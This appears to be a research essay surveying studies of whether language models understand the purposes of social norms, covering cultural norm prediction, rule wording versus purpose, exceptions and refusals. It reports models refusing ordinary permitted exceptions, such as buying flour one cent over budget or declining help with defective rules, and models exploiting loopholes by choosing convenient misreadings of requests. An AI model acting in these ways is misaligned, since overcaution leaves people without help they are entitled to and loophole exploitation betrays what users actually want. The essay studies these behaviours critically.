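*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that can see all of its earlier reasoning with one that solves each subtask in isolation. The two can do about equally well on familiar kinds of problem, but on unfamiliar ones the model that sees everything may fail because it has come to rely on text outside the current subtask. That model can represent the correct rule, but training leads it to a shortcut because the shortcut is simpler.

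One way to interpret the odds of 1 to 20 in the worked example is as a preference for simple rules, but that preference needn't always favour the surface reading. A model can easily memorise five exceptions, but five hundred exceptions of many different kinds would take up more room than the functional rule that explains them all. A model should therefore learn a norm's function more easily when people have argued about the norm in many different settings than when it appears in a single ethnography, however detailed.

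### The octopus on the telegraph cable

A more radical objection is that a model trained on text can't learn what words mean, let alone what a norm is for. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. They argue that a system trained only to predict form can't learn this relation, however much text it sees.

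In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It gets by in small talk. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" When she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help her.

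*The Singleton Fallacy*, a 2021 reply, asks whether there would be any limit in principle to what the octopus could learn if it had instead spent twenty years reading all the text on the internet. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text makes no difference.

More recent evidence suggests that text contains more information about the outside world than they allowed. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews studies of embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or images. Embeddings learned separately from text, pictures, sounds and brain recordings have similar internal structures. If "coconut" relates to other words in roughly the same way that pictures of coconuts relate to other pictures, then an octopus that later saw some pictures might be able to match them to the words it knew.

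Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, but they also differ from the systems the argument was about. Post-training adds human judgments, and many models learn from images too. Bender and Koller accept that such signals could teach a system some meaning, so their argument now applies mainly to what pretraining contributes.

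The octopus argument matters less for norms than it first appears to. To work out that pooling unpredictable catches evens out the food supply, a model needs to represent how catches, spoilage and hunger affect one another. People write about these constantly, and the model doesn't need direct experience of hunting or eating. The argument is more serious where a norm depends on tacit skill or has effects that nobody ever described.

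At the other extreme, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models grasp human morality before any post-training. For them, the concept of fairness consists of everything that fairness signifies and everything that signifies fairness, and a model learns a great many such links from text. This may be right about concepts, but the links can leave out a norm's function. If nobody has connected sliced fish with toxins, even a perfect grasp of what "sliced fish" means to the people who avoid it doesn't include the toxins.

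In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) ask what language models are good for rather than whether they understand. They regard models as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, that help people pass on what others have already found out. Children can also find out new things. Suppose you need to draw a circle and have no compass. People often mention compasses with rulers, but you could trace the round base of a teapot. To see this, you have to think about what the teapot can do, rather than what it is usually mentioned with.

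Yiu and colleagues put "yet" in their title, and their 2023 comparison is poor evidence of what current models can do, but their distinction between transmission and discovery is still useful. A model can pass on a norm's function by transmission alone if somebody has written that function down, but otherwise the model has to discover it.

### If people complete patterns too

All of these objections compare a model that has picked up patterns with a person who understands. Leibo and colleagues, in their theory of appropriateness, argue that people mostly rely on patterns too. They propose that the brain contains something like a language model, trained by the surrounding culture, and that people usually decide what to do by completing a pattern, implicitly answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such ..." A guest who sees an apple and a plate doesn't need to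 remember a rule against eating plates. On this view, even weighing costs and benefits is a habit that some communities teach and enforce, as economists do when they reject a paper that breaks the axioms of rational choice.

If the theory is right, hunters who share meat out of custom understand the norm's function no better than a model does. The function is the effect on the camp when everyone shares. Most people who follow the norm lack this insight, so it would be unfair to fault a model for lacking it too. A better test would be whether a group of models that complete the pattern would get the benefit.

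The theory is more a proposal than a finding. Leibo and colleagues reinterpret existing results and argue that their account explains them with fewer assumptions than theories in which people maximise a reward. They conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms. The AI newcomers that had to work out a community's rules for writing messages often failed, though they had much less information than a human newcomer would.

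The theory also largely assumes that a model trained on enough of a culture's text is a good stand-in for the patterns its members share. This is most doubtful for implicit norms, which people can't put into words. Text can still convey some of these norms through examples. Novels contain thousands of apologies, and a reader can learn from them how to apologise without seeing a rule. But novels seldom describe how far apart characters stand, so they are a poorer source for norms about personal distance.

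The theory also isn't meant to explain where culture came from, so it leaves out the selection that gave some norms their functions. While conditions stay the same, it may make little difference that a hunter lives by a norm and a model has only been trained on text about it. When conditions change, a camp that keeps following an outdated rule can at least notice that it is going hungry, but a model that keeps recommending the rule gets no such feedback unless someone provides it.

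## Testing which norms a model knows, and whose

Stating a norm is the easiest to test of the four things a model might do with it. Researchers usually describe an act in a situation, such as singing on a bus, and ask the model to rate how appropriate it is on a numerical scale. They then compare the answer with the average rating from a survey.

### Predicting what Americans think

For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as flirting at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. The study also had 555 participants, all Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 five times to estimate the average American rating of each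 scenario, and averaged its answers.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the average rating by a mean of 0.68 points, less than any participant's own ratings did. Among three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.76 points, GPT-5 by 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.87, and each was closer to the average than at least 98% of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average and the participants were not. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate how appropriate something is, they mostly report what they think others accept. But personal taste must play some part. If you dislike dogs, you might give a 5 to bringing one to the park when the average is 8, even though you know most people don't mind. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, people will differ from the average by about 1.6 points, even if they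 all know what it is. Asking people to guess the average too would be a fairer test. Even so, an error of 0.68 on this scale shows that the model knows a lot about what Americans approve of.

The models tended to make the same mistakes. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so another developer's model provides only a partly independent check. Three of the four underestimated how acceptable it is to read in church. GPT-4.5 rated it 2.73, whereas the participants, who were probably thinking of hymn books and Bibles, rated it 6.43.

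All four models also underestimated the rating for mumbling at the movies, which participants put at 4.00 and the models between 1.0 and 1.9. Strimling and colleagues suggest that mumbling usually sounds rude, but in a cinema it is the most considerate way to talk. If so, the models' ratings reflected the word's usual associations, while participants considered why people keep quiet in a cinema. But "mumble at the movies" is an odd phrase, and a rating near the middle of the scale may only mean that participants were unsure how to judge it.

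### What a good estimate requires

A table of the 555 averages would have zero error but contain no information about what any norm achieves. The models must be doing more than looking up answers, since hardly anyone has written about doing jigsaw puzzles in elevators. But a simple method that uses only 52 numbers, and no information about the purpose of norms, might account for most of their accuracy. It scores each behaviour by how acceptable it usually is and each situation by how much people tolerate there, then adds the two scores. Fighting would score low because it is unacceptable nearly everywhere, and your own room would score high because almost anything is acceptable there.

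The shortcut fails when the situation changes a behaviour's effect, as with mumbling in a cinema. These scenarios would reveal whether a model understands a norm's function, but they barely affect the overall score. Being wrong by 3 points on each of ten scenarios adds only about 0.05 to a model's average error across 555.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* assumes that a model is more likely to accept a statement the more often people endorse it in the training data. Such a model would predict survey averages very well, even for norms that no longer served their function.

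Ratings also leave out the conditions attached to a norm. Danes generally avoid small talk on public transport, for example, but not when the train is late. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) therefore compare advice, which can state such conditions, in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*. They took 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel of guests advises listeners, and checked whether models recommended the same actions as the panel. This still doesn't test whether a model knows the reasons for a recommendation, because they deliberately ignore motives and count two recommendations as the same if the actions match.

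### Ninety societies

American norms are probably the easiest for models to predict, since Americans write so much of the text that models learn from. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. Four models estimated each scenario's average rating in each society.

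The researchers separated the size of the differences between societies from their pattern. Suppose three societies rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and 1. Estimates of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 match the pattern but show only 40% of the spread. If a model instead estimates 1, 0 and −1, the spread is right but the pattern is reversed, so the correlation with the actual ratings is −1.

| Model | Estimated spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation across societies, for the same scenario | Correlation across scenarios, within the same society | Respondents less accurate than the model, in the average society |
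|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

All four models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were good at judging which acts a society accepts more than others, but poor at judging which societies are more accepting of a given act. Some acts are much less acceptable than others nearly everywhere, so a model could do fairly well at the first task by giving the same answers for every society. The near-perfect record against individual Americans also didn't carry over, and in one society GPT-5.4 was more accurate than only 2% of respondents.

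The models did better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar, and that few people write about where it is normal to chat.

In a test on 16 societies, asking models in the local language helped modestly. But even when asked in Arabic, no model recovered the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia.

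The survey relied on convenience samples, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. This weakness probably doesn't explain the result, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly improved its accuracy. Eriksson and colleagues also can't tell whether the models lack knowledge or the prompts failed to elicit it.

They also tested whether models know how norms have changed. They compared the models' estimates for the present and for twenty years earlier with two surveys of 26 societies. Without the scenarios about headphones, where the change is well known, three of the four models' estimates had almost no correlation with the measured change, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's had a correlation of 0.35. The measured change is uncertain because the two surveys sampled different people. But if models don't know when norms changed, they lack some useful evidence about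 function, because a norm loosening when circumstances change is a clue to what it was for.

### Moral questions

Models may do no better on moral norms than on minor ones, such as whether to laugh in an elevator. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave six open models a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and purity, and asked them to answer as people from 19 cultures. Human answers varied a great deal between cultures, especially on those three concerns, but Llama 3.1 8B's answers varied much less. Mistral 7B's varied more than Llama's but were consistently far from the human ones. Larger models were not reliably better. The larger Mistral model came closer to human answers than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one.

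The results don't uniformly support Münker's conclusion that models flatten moral diversity. Mistral 7B's answers showed no significant difference between cultures on 34 of the 36 items, but Qwen 2.5 7B's differed significantly on 34, though those differences may not match the ones between human answers. The reported distances from human answers are also hard to interpret, because one is 4.3 and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can be at most 4 apart.

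Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences instead of asking for ratings. In one pair, for example, one sentence called divorce always justifiable in a certain country and the other called it never justifiable. Correlations with an international Pew Research Center survey ranged from 0.57 for one Gemma model to −0.60 for a Llama 2 model. These figures combine all countries and topics, so a model could score well if its probabilities reflected which topics are more widely accepted, even if they didn't capture how countries differ.

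Models also give similar answers across languages when nobody asks them to describe a culture. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) compared the morals that people and models drew from stories in 14 languages. Nearly all the models drew morals that were more alike across languages than people's were. For one story, GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

### One standard of right and wrong

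A model may get a foreign norm wrong because its training data included too little about it, or because the model's own representation of right and wrong biases its answer. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, looked for the second problem in 12 small open models. They gave each model thousands of short descriptions of acts that people in the United States, Canada and Britain had labelled right or wrong. They then found a direction in the model's internal representations that separated the acts labelled right from those labelled wrong.

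They then gave the models 1,818 scenes of everyday etiquette from 75 countries, such as a guest in Lebanon presenting flowers with both hands. The further an acceptable scene lay from the "right" end of that direction, the more the models tended to reject it. In Mistral 7B, the correlation was −0.50 after pretraining and −0.70 after instruction tuning, a form of post-training. The correlation strengthened similarly in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Llama 2 7B. Most of the Gemma models showed little of the pattern. Scenes from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa lay furthest from "right".

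The scenes did not name the country, so falling back on a general sense of right and wrong was not unreasonable. Multiple-choice questions that name the culture provide better evidence. In five of the six instruction-tuned models, the model's answers lay closer to "right" than the correct answers did, though the difference was usually small.

Ramezani and Xu also pushed one model's internal numbers towards "right" while it judged the scenes. Its overall score improved, but the model accepted more of the unacceptable customs as well as more of the acceptable ones. This shows that the direction affects the model's judgments, but pushing along it doesn't make the model better at telling cultures apart.

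This kind of error could hide a norm's function. On one account, when Awá men mock someone for his bright feathers, they show the group that its members still enforce their rules. The mockery may seem unkind to an outsider, but a model that labels it wrong may misreport an important part of the norm.

### When an average fits nobody

Making societies' norms look alike removes their function only where the norms differ because of local conditions. Some norms differ by accident, since conformity can lead two groups to adopt opposite customs.

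For food sharing, the loss could be serious. Hunters who each fail on 60% of days can protect themselves against shortages by sharing in a group of six. Hadza hunters relying on large game, who each fail on 96% of days, would need a group of about 75 for the same protection. A model that averaged the two would recommend groups of about 40. The Hadza group would then have no large game on 20% of days (0.96⁴⁰), and the other group would divide its meat among 34 more hunters than it needs to.

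Even a model that knows which camp needs the larger group could get the sizes wrong. If it halved the difference between the camps, as the four models roughly did with everyday norms, it would recommend groups of 23 and 58. A group of 58 hunters would still go without on 9% of days, about twice as often as a group of 75. The example shows how an estimate can be near the world average and still be bad advice everywhere, though nobody has tested models' advice on sharing in this way.

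### Who objects, and how

A norm exists only if people uphold it, so knowing a norm includes knowing what happens to someone who breaks it. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected 450 everyday violations from Reddit and asked 871 people and six models what various observers would and should do about them. Observers could do nothing, gossip, confront or avoid the violator, tell an authority, or show approval.

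People expected reactions to depend heavily on the relationship. Doing nothing made up 22% of the expected reactions from family and close friends, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the same groups. All six models predicted too much punishment, and their predictions were worst for strangers. The three open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. When asked what observers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

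The models also largely missed a gentler form of enforcement. People expected an offender's family and close friends to feel some shame or guilt, which might lead them to apologise or make amends on the offender's behalf. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people expected close observers to feel, but only 4% to 11% of those in the models' answers.

Rai and colleagues suspect that training text contains more outrage than restraint. This is plausible because people seldom post about rude behavior they saw and didn't object to. Post-training may also contribute by rewarding clear condemnation. The study tested only post-trained models, so it can't separate the two causes.

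The human answers are raters' guesses about how others would react to a short story, not records of real behaviour. Some scenarios had only three raters, and raters agreed only moderately overall. Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If these raters did too, the models are even further from real behaviour than the comparison suggests.

Such errors matter to anyone who relies on a model to judge whether a norm will hold. In the camp of 20, members lose 5 by following the rule, and those who break it lose 1 for each person who punishes them. If a model predicts ten punishers, it will also predict that people comply. But if only four members would actually punish, a rule-breaker loses only 4, so self-interested members will break the rule.

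## Testing whether a model follows a rule's purpose or its wording

Following a rule's wording usually gives the same answer as following its purpose, so researchers can't tell from ordinary cases which one a model is following. They therefore look for cases where the two conflict.

### Dirty feet and new shoes

Suppose the owner of a flat bans shoes indoors to keep the floor clean. Four visitors arrive:

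| | Dirties the floor | Leaves the floor clean |
|---|---|---|
| Wears shoes | Dirty boots | Brand-new shoes |
| Wears no shoes | Dirty bare feet | Clean bare feet |

The visitor in dirty boots violates both the rule's wording and its purpose, and the visitor with clean bare feet satisfies both. The visitor in new shoes violates the wording but doesn't harm the floor, while the visitor with dirty feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose.

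Researchers ask people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agree that each visitor broke the rule. Suppose the average ratings are 6.5 for the dirty boots, 4.5 for the new shoes, 3.5 for the dirty feet and 1.5 for the clean feet. The visitors in shoes average 5.5 and the others average 2.5, so the wording has a weight of 3. The visitors who dirty the floor average 5 and the others average 3, so the purpose has a weight of 2. In this example the two weights account for all four ratings:

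rating = 1.5 + 3*T* + 2*P*

*T* is 1 if the visitor breaks the wording and 0 otherwise, and *P* is 1 if the visitor defeats the purpose and 0 otherwise. A strict literalist who used the whole scale would have a weight of 6 on the wording and 0 on the purpose. Real ratings aren't exactly the sum of the two effects, so researchers also estimate whether doing both counts for more or less than that sum. They use mixed-effects models, which account for some participants giving higher ratings to everything.

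"Purpose" in these experiments means what the rule-maker wanted. That can differ from a norm's function, which depends on why the norm lasted.

### Old cases and new ones

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) reports five experiments that used this design with 13 models. The first experiment used rules about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and the shooting of wild animals. In the restaurant case, the owner bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. Bringing in a well-trained guide dog therefore violates only the rule's wording, while bringing in a naughty pet monkey violates only its purpose.

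These cases came from an earlier study and were already online, so a model could have memorised the answers. Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set, in which a squawking parrot took the place of the monkey. They gave both sets to four models whose training data ended before the new cases existed: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Each person (115 in total) and each model run (240 per model) rated either the old cases or the new ones.

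A rule's wording and its purpose both affected the judgements of people and every model. People gave the wording a weight of 3.08 in the old cases and 2.78 in the new ones. The models' weights on wording ranged from 3.08 to 4.2 in the old cases and from 2.62 to 3.54 in the new ones. Their weights on purpose ranged from 1.7 to 2.56 in the old cases and from 2.43 to 3.19 in the new ones.

The researchers had tried to make the old and new sets of cases equivalent and had predicted no difference between them. But both people and all four models relied less on wording in the new cases. Memorising the old answers would not by itself explain why the models shifted in the same direction as people. The human shift was only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, however, and the models' shifts were larger.

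The second experiment used four newer and cheaper models: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and sometimes reversed the scale, so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". The rule's wording and its purpose still affected the ratings in every version. Across models and versions, the median correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was about 0.91, and the lowest was about 0.78, for GPT-5 mini. The "new" cases were online by then, so this experiment tested whether the results depended on the phrasing of the prompt, not whether the models had memorised the cases.

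The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because a model could ignore a rule's purpose and still correlate strongly with people's ratings. In the example of the four visitors, a strict literalist's ratings would correlate with people's at 3/√13, or about 0.83. Most of that agreement comes from the dirty boots and the clean feet, the two cases nobody disputes. The weights on purpose are much better evidence that the models took purpose into account.

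The models also gave less varied answers than people did. In the first experiment, people's ratings of the same case had an average standard deviation of 1.16 points, compared with 0.57 to 0.70 for the models, though the difference was not statistically significant for Gemini and Llama. The models varied less even though the researchers had set each one's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to match the human spread as closely as possible. A hundred runs of one model may therefore fail to show how much people disagree about a case like the new shoes.

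### Four seconds or fifteen

In the earlier human study, people relied less on a rule's wording and more on its purpose when they were under time pressure. Some participants had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. On a yes-or-no question, the hurried group gave wording a weight of 0.48 and purpose a weight of 0.39, compared with 0.66 and 0.24 for the group that waited. Apparently people first ask whether anyone did harm, and a pause lets them hold that reaction back.

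Nunes and colleagues told models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they must reflect for 15 seconds, but the models gave a one-token answer in both cases, so they had the same time to think. The instruction should not change the answers of a model that understands the rule well, whereas a model that reproduces the published human results should become more literal when told to wait.

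Telling GPT-4o and Llama to reflect didn't change their answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus became more literal about cases like the new shoes when told to reflect, as people do, but Claude moved the opposite way from people on cases like the dirty feet. The instruction affected all four of the cheaper models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while Qwen 3 and GPT-5 mini gave purpose more weight when told to wait, the reverse of what people do. These effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the effects of the rule's wording and purpose never did. Some models may therefore be imitating people in the details, but imitation doesn't explain the main result.

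The last experiment changed how much reasoning five recent models did before answering. This made no detectable difference for three of them. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on wording (the weight it gave wording fell from 0.79 to 0.69) and GPT-OSS 120B found fewer violations. Nunes and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply rules fluently, without working through a series of steps. They also read a small sample of the models' written reasoning. It mostly concerned the rule's wording, even where a case violated only the purpose, and seldom mentioned the purpose.

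### Messier rules

In all of these cases, it is obvious whether someone has broken the rule as worded. Real disputes are often about what the words cover, and *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgements about the ordinary meaning of legal language correlate at best moderately with people's. Real rules also come in groups. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models' verdicts on whether a response broke a rule changed significantly for 65% to 79% of rules when the models were also shown the other rules in the set. The models tended to become more lenient.

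Models seem to recognise when judges argue from text or purpose. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked three law-trained annotators 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, and leading models agreed with the annotators nearly as often.

The models had more difficulty using this knowledge to predict how an unnamed judge would decide a case from a profile of that judge's philosophy. They were right 62% of the time on average, where chance was 50%. Without a profile, their answers matched the court's majority 91% of the time. Adding the profile raised their accuracy on dissenting judges from 9% to 41%, but they still got most dissenters wrong.

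### Exceptions and loopholes

An early test, *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), collected human judgements on 148 short cases about jumping a queue, interfering with a neighbour's property, and cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. For example, 88% of people would let a diabetic who urgently needed sugar order without queueing, but only 5% would let someone go first because their flight left in three hours.

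The researchers invented the pool rule and varied the reason for it. In some versions the splashing would ruin the children's art, and in others the noise would distract them. This design separates purpose from wording unusually well, because the same jump can be harmless under one reason and harmful under the other. When the rule was meant to protect the art, only 32% of people would let a small girl cannonball if she made a big splash but little noise.

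InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, had an F1 score of only 54 out of 100, against 49 for random guessing. F1 penalises both missed exceptions and false ones. Nearly all the model's errors (98.5%) came from applying the rule when an exception was justified. For instance, it would forbid cannonballing to protect an art class even on a day when no class was being held. Jin and colleagues then had the model answer questions about the rule's purpose and about who would gain or lose before giving a verdict, which raised the score to 64. The model had the most difficulty with the question about purpose, which it answered correctly only 40% of the time, against 37% for guessing. The much better results of Nunes and colleagues show that models have improved a lot since then, although the two tests used different cases.

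Someone who exploits a loophole obeys a rule's words but defeats its purpose, as with the dirty bare feet. Nunes and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models could tell exploiting a loophole from breaking a rule outright. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) then tested whether models would exploit loopholes themselves. In one scenario, a model is told to keep as many gold rings as it can while complying with the user, who asks for "some gold rings". The user almost certainly wants more than one, but the model can take "some" to mean one. Models with competing goals like these chose the convenient misreading. A model can therefore understand a request's purpose and still follow only its wording.

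### Judging and acting

Judging that someone has broken a rule is also different from deciding what to do about it. Most people might say that the guide dog breaks the restaurant's rule but still show its owner to a table.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and 13 models to act under a stated policy. In one scenario, a friend wants flour for a birthday cake and has told you not to pay more than $10, but the flour costs $10.01. In another, a shop accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Most people would make an exception, with 92% buying the flour and 73% processing the return. The models nearly always refused in both scenarios.

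People also considered how far a case exceeded the limit. For example, 91% refused a delivery 15 miles outside a company's delivery area, but 60% approved one 0.01 miles outside. The researchers tested ten scenarios in six versions each. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48.

Telling the models to reason from an ethical theory barely helped. When GPT-4o was told to consider only outcomes, it still refused to buy the flour, because the friend might be upset that it had ignored the instruction. Further training helped more. After GPT-4o was trained on 50 people's explanations of their decisions in a single scenario, the average gap between its refusal rates and people's in other scenarios fell from 43 percentage points to 24. The model could probably already weigh these considerations but had a strong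 tendency not to act on them, since so few examples had such a wide effect.

The scenarios made the models look somewhat more rigid than they would be in use, because the models had to answer yes or no, while a real assistant could text the friend. DiSorbo and colleagues also note that professionals might follow policy more closely than the members of the public they surveyed.

Newer models handle exceptions well when a profession has written them down. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested twelve models on 107 scenarios about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, based on the codes of medicine, law, finance and national security. Most scenarios tested ordinary rules, but 24 tested recognised exceptions, such as British medical guidance that lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. The models recommended the appropriate action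 95.9% of the time on average.

The models' reasons were much less reliable. Depending on the model, only 25.6% to 76.9% of answers appealed to the correct professional standard, and the others often gave general moral reasons instead. The models' actions also changed with the stakes, with the share of appropriate answers differing by an average of 10 percentage points between low- and high-stakes versions of a scenario. The professional rule required the same thing in both versions, so a model that applied the rule according to its purpose would have had less reason to change its answer.

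The flour and medical cases may differ because textbooks and codes of practice discuss the medical exceptions at length, but not when to overspend by one cent. To make that exception, a model has to infer that the friend wanted to avoid an expensive bag of flour and would rather pay the extra cent than go without a cake.

### Rules that no longer deserve compliance

Sometimes the problem lies in the rule itself. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, put 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule to 18 model configurations, which included several versions of some models. In 209 of the requests the rule was sound. In the others, the authority had no right to make the rule, its content was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. Another model judged the responses:

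| Share of responses | Defective rule or justified exception | Sound rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model helped | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| Model helped, leaving out requests that called for dangerous knowledge | 40.4% | 7.1% |
| Model discussed whether the rule deserved compliance | 57.5% | 4.5% |

The models distinguished between good and bad rules, but they declined 75.4% of requests in the first group. Some of these requests called for dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system, but that explains only part of the refusals. The models still declined 59.6% of the requests that could be answered helpfully without such knowledge.

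Models were only slightly more likely to help when they discussed the defect. Pattison and colleagues report that 56.5% of refusals discussed it, compared with 57.5% of all responses, which implies that models helped in about 26% of the cases where they discussed the defect and 23% of the cases where they didn't. These pooled figures may understate the link within individual models, since Grok-4 helped the most and discussed defects the least. The judging model also counted more responses as discussing the defect than human reviewers did, so the true overall share is probably below 57.5%.

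Two kinds of defective rule are especially relevant to norms that have lost their function. Pattison and colleagues call a rule obsolete if the facts behind it have changed. They say a rule lacks coordination practices if it depends on a system that doesn't exist, as when a town makes residents sort their recycling into five categories but sends it all to the same landfill. They group these two kinds with four other kinds of indefensible content, including rules that require discrimination, and report results only for the whole group. On average, the models helped with about 24% of requests in this group and discussed the defect in about 57%, close to the overall figures. It is unknown whether the models treat an obsolete rule differently from a cruel one.

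The researchers themselves had trouble judging obsolescence consistently. Their definition gives the example of a 1996 ban on satellite dishes, written when dishes were six feet wide and now applied to receivers the size of a laptop. But in their instructions for screening the cases, they reject a very similar example because residents may have disliked the look of any receiver, however small, and later accept another version of it. The ban is obsolete if it was about size but not if it was about appearance, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

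### Whether refusing is a fault

Pattison and colleagues regard these refusals as a failure of moral reasoning. They argue that people who face unjust rules used to find advice in public forums, and that this shared knowledge will stop growing if people turn to models that won't give such advice.

One defence of the models is that they can't check what a user tells them. The researchers knew that the defects were real because they had removed any case in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, but a model has only the user's account. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who tell a certain story are telling the truth, helping an honest person does 1 unit of good, and helping a dishonest one does 1 unit of harm. Helping all 100 does 40 units of good and 60 of harm, so the model should decline even though many of the stories are true. If helping a dishonest person does only half a unit of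 harm, the total harm falls to 30 units and the model should help.

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so if one copy wrongly grants an exception, the others may grant it too, to everyone who learns to tell the same story.

The measure also counts a response as declining if it agreed the rule was unjust, explained how to appeal and suggested a lawful alternative, but did not give the user the help they asked for. For many obsolete rules, such a response may be the best one. If nobody objects to the small receivers, asking the residents' association to change the rule helps the next household too. A rule that looks pointless may also have a use that neither the user nor the model can see, which matters when deciding whether to keep a norm whose purpose is unknown.

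Caution doesn't explain everything, because some models were both careful and helpful. Among the requests that called for no dangerous knowledge, Gemini 3.1 Pro helped with 64% of those involving a defective rule or a justified exception, and with only 3 of the 70 involving a sound rule. The standard version of GPT-5.4 helped with 21% and 2 of the 70, so it refused far more people with a good case and was hardly any better at protecting sound rules. Grok-4 helped with 83%, but also with 43 of the 70 involving sound rules, so a general willingness to help doesn't solve the problem either. The test included few borderline rules, where Gemini's greater willingness to help might have caused more errors.

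Refusal is a poor measure of whether a model understands a rule. A model may see that a rule no longer serves its purpose but still refuse because it can't verify the user's story, or because its training discourages helping anyone break any rule. Researchers can test understanding better by asking the model what the rule achieves in a particular case, and testing separately what the model will do.

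### When nobody states the purpose

The experiments on shoes and dogs told participants what each rule was for. Jin and colleagues stated the purpose of the pool rule, and most people know why queues exist. Pattison and colleagues kept only cases with an obvious defect. A model can do well on all these tests and still miss the function of a norm like the Fijian taboo on eating shark, whose followers don't describe its main benefit correctly.

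A test of hidden functions would need a norm that nobody has explained in print but whose function the experimenter knows. A simulation could provide one. Suppose simulated villagers start with random food rules and copy healthier neighbours. After the first rains, runoff from one hillside poisons the water below it. Striped fish live only in that stretch of the river, and a rule against eating them after the rains gradually spreads because it prevents poisoning. Preventing poisoning is therefore the rule's function. The experimenter also gives the villagers a mistaken explanation for the rule, that fishing in the river after the rains angers a spirit.

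The model would read the rule, the villagers' explanation, and records of who ate what, where they caught it and who fell ill. It would not read about the runoff's effects. It would then advise families about new meals that vary in three ways:

- whether the fish is striped, which is what the wording covers
- whether it came from the river, which is what the villagers' explanation covers
- whether the water lay below the hillside, which determines whether the fish is poisonous

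This gives eight kinds of meal, such as a striped fish from a pond above the hillside, which only the wording forbids, or a plain fish from a pond below it, which only the function rules out. If the model rates how strongly it would advise against each meal, the experimenter can estimate its three weights in the same way as for the four visitors:

advice = *a* + *w*₁ × striped + *w*₂ × river + *w*₃ × below the hillside

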